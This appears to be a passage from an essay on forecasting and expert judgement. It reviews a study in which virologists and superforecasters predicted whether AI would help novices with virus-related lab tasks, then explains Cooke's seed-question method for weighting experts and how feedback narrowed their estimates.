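A later study found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. Over eight weeks, 153 novices in the trial attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI models from mid-2025.

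| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

Participants had expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant difference. Experts had underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as assuming everything will come sooner than experts think, would have fixed both mistakes.

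The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts. This is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. It is still a reason to test how well experts forecast instead of relying on their credentials.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method for weighting experts by how well they perform on test questions. Each expert answers "seed questions" whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The experts give ranges that they think are, say, 90 percent likely to contain the true value. They score well if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim and are narrow enough to be informative. Experts with good scores count for more in the final average, and those with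 very poor scores may not count at all.

Suppose one expert puts the chance that a safeguard will fail at 10 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. The simple average is 30 percent. If the first expert's test results earn a weight of 0.8 and the second's a weight of 0.2, the weighted average is

0.8 × 10 percent + 0.2 × 50 percent = 18 percent

Parry and colleagues did something similar to Cooke's method when they looked separately at the 15 people who had best predicted the trial. These people's median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. Even these people disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a more than seventyfold range.

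Feedback did more to narrow the range. Three months later, 65 participants learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, and their estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Because they received both kinds of information at once, it is unclear how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from following the group.

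Participants had also said how they would react to future trials. For example, if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Similarly, a rater of AGI responses who doubts that constitutions will work could say in advance which test results would change their mind, and by how much. The rater would then find it harder to explain away a surprising result, and critics would know which experiments were worth running.

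These methods work best when the seed questions resemble the question that matters. Organisers could ask whether a bill will pass by a certain date, or how often a new model will misbehave in a test that nobody has run yet. Good answers would identify people worth listening to about politics or current models, but would be weaker evidence about who understands superintelligence. Yudkowsky would presumably give a good record on such questions little weight and Christiano more, since they disagree about how much we can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones.
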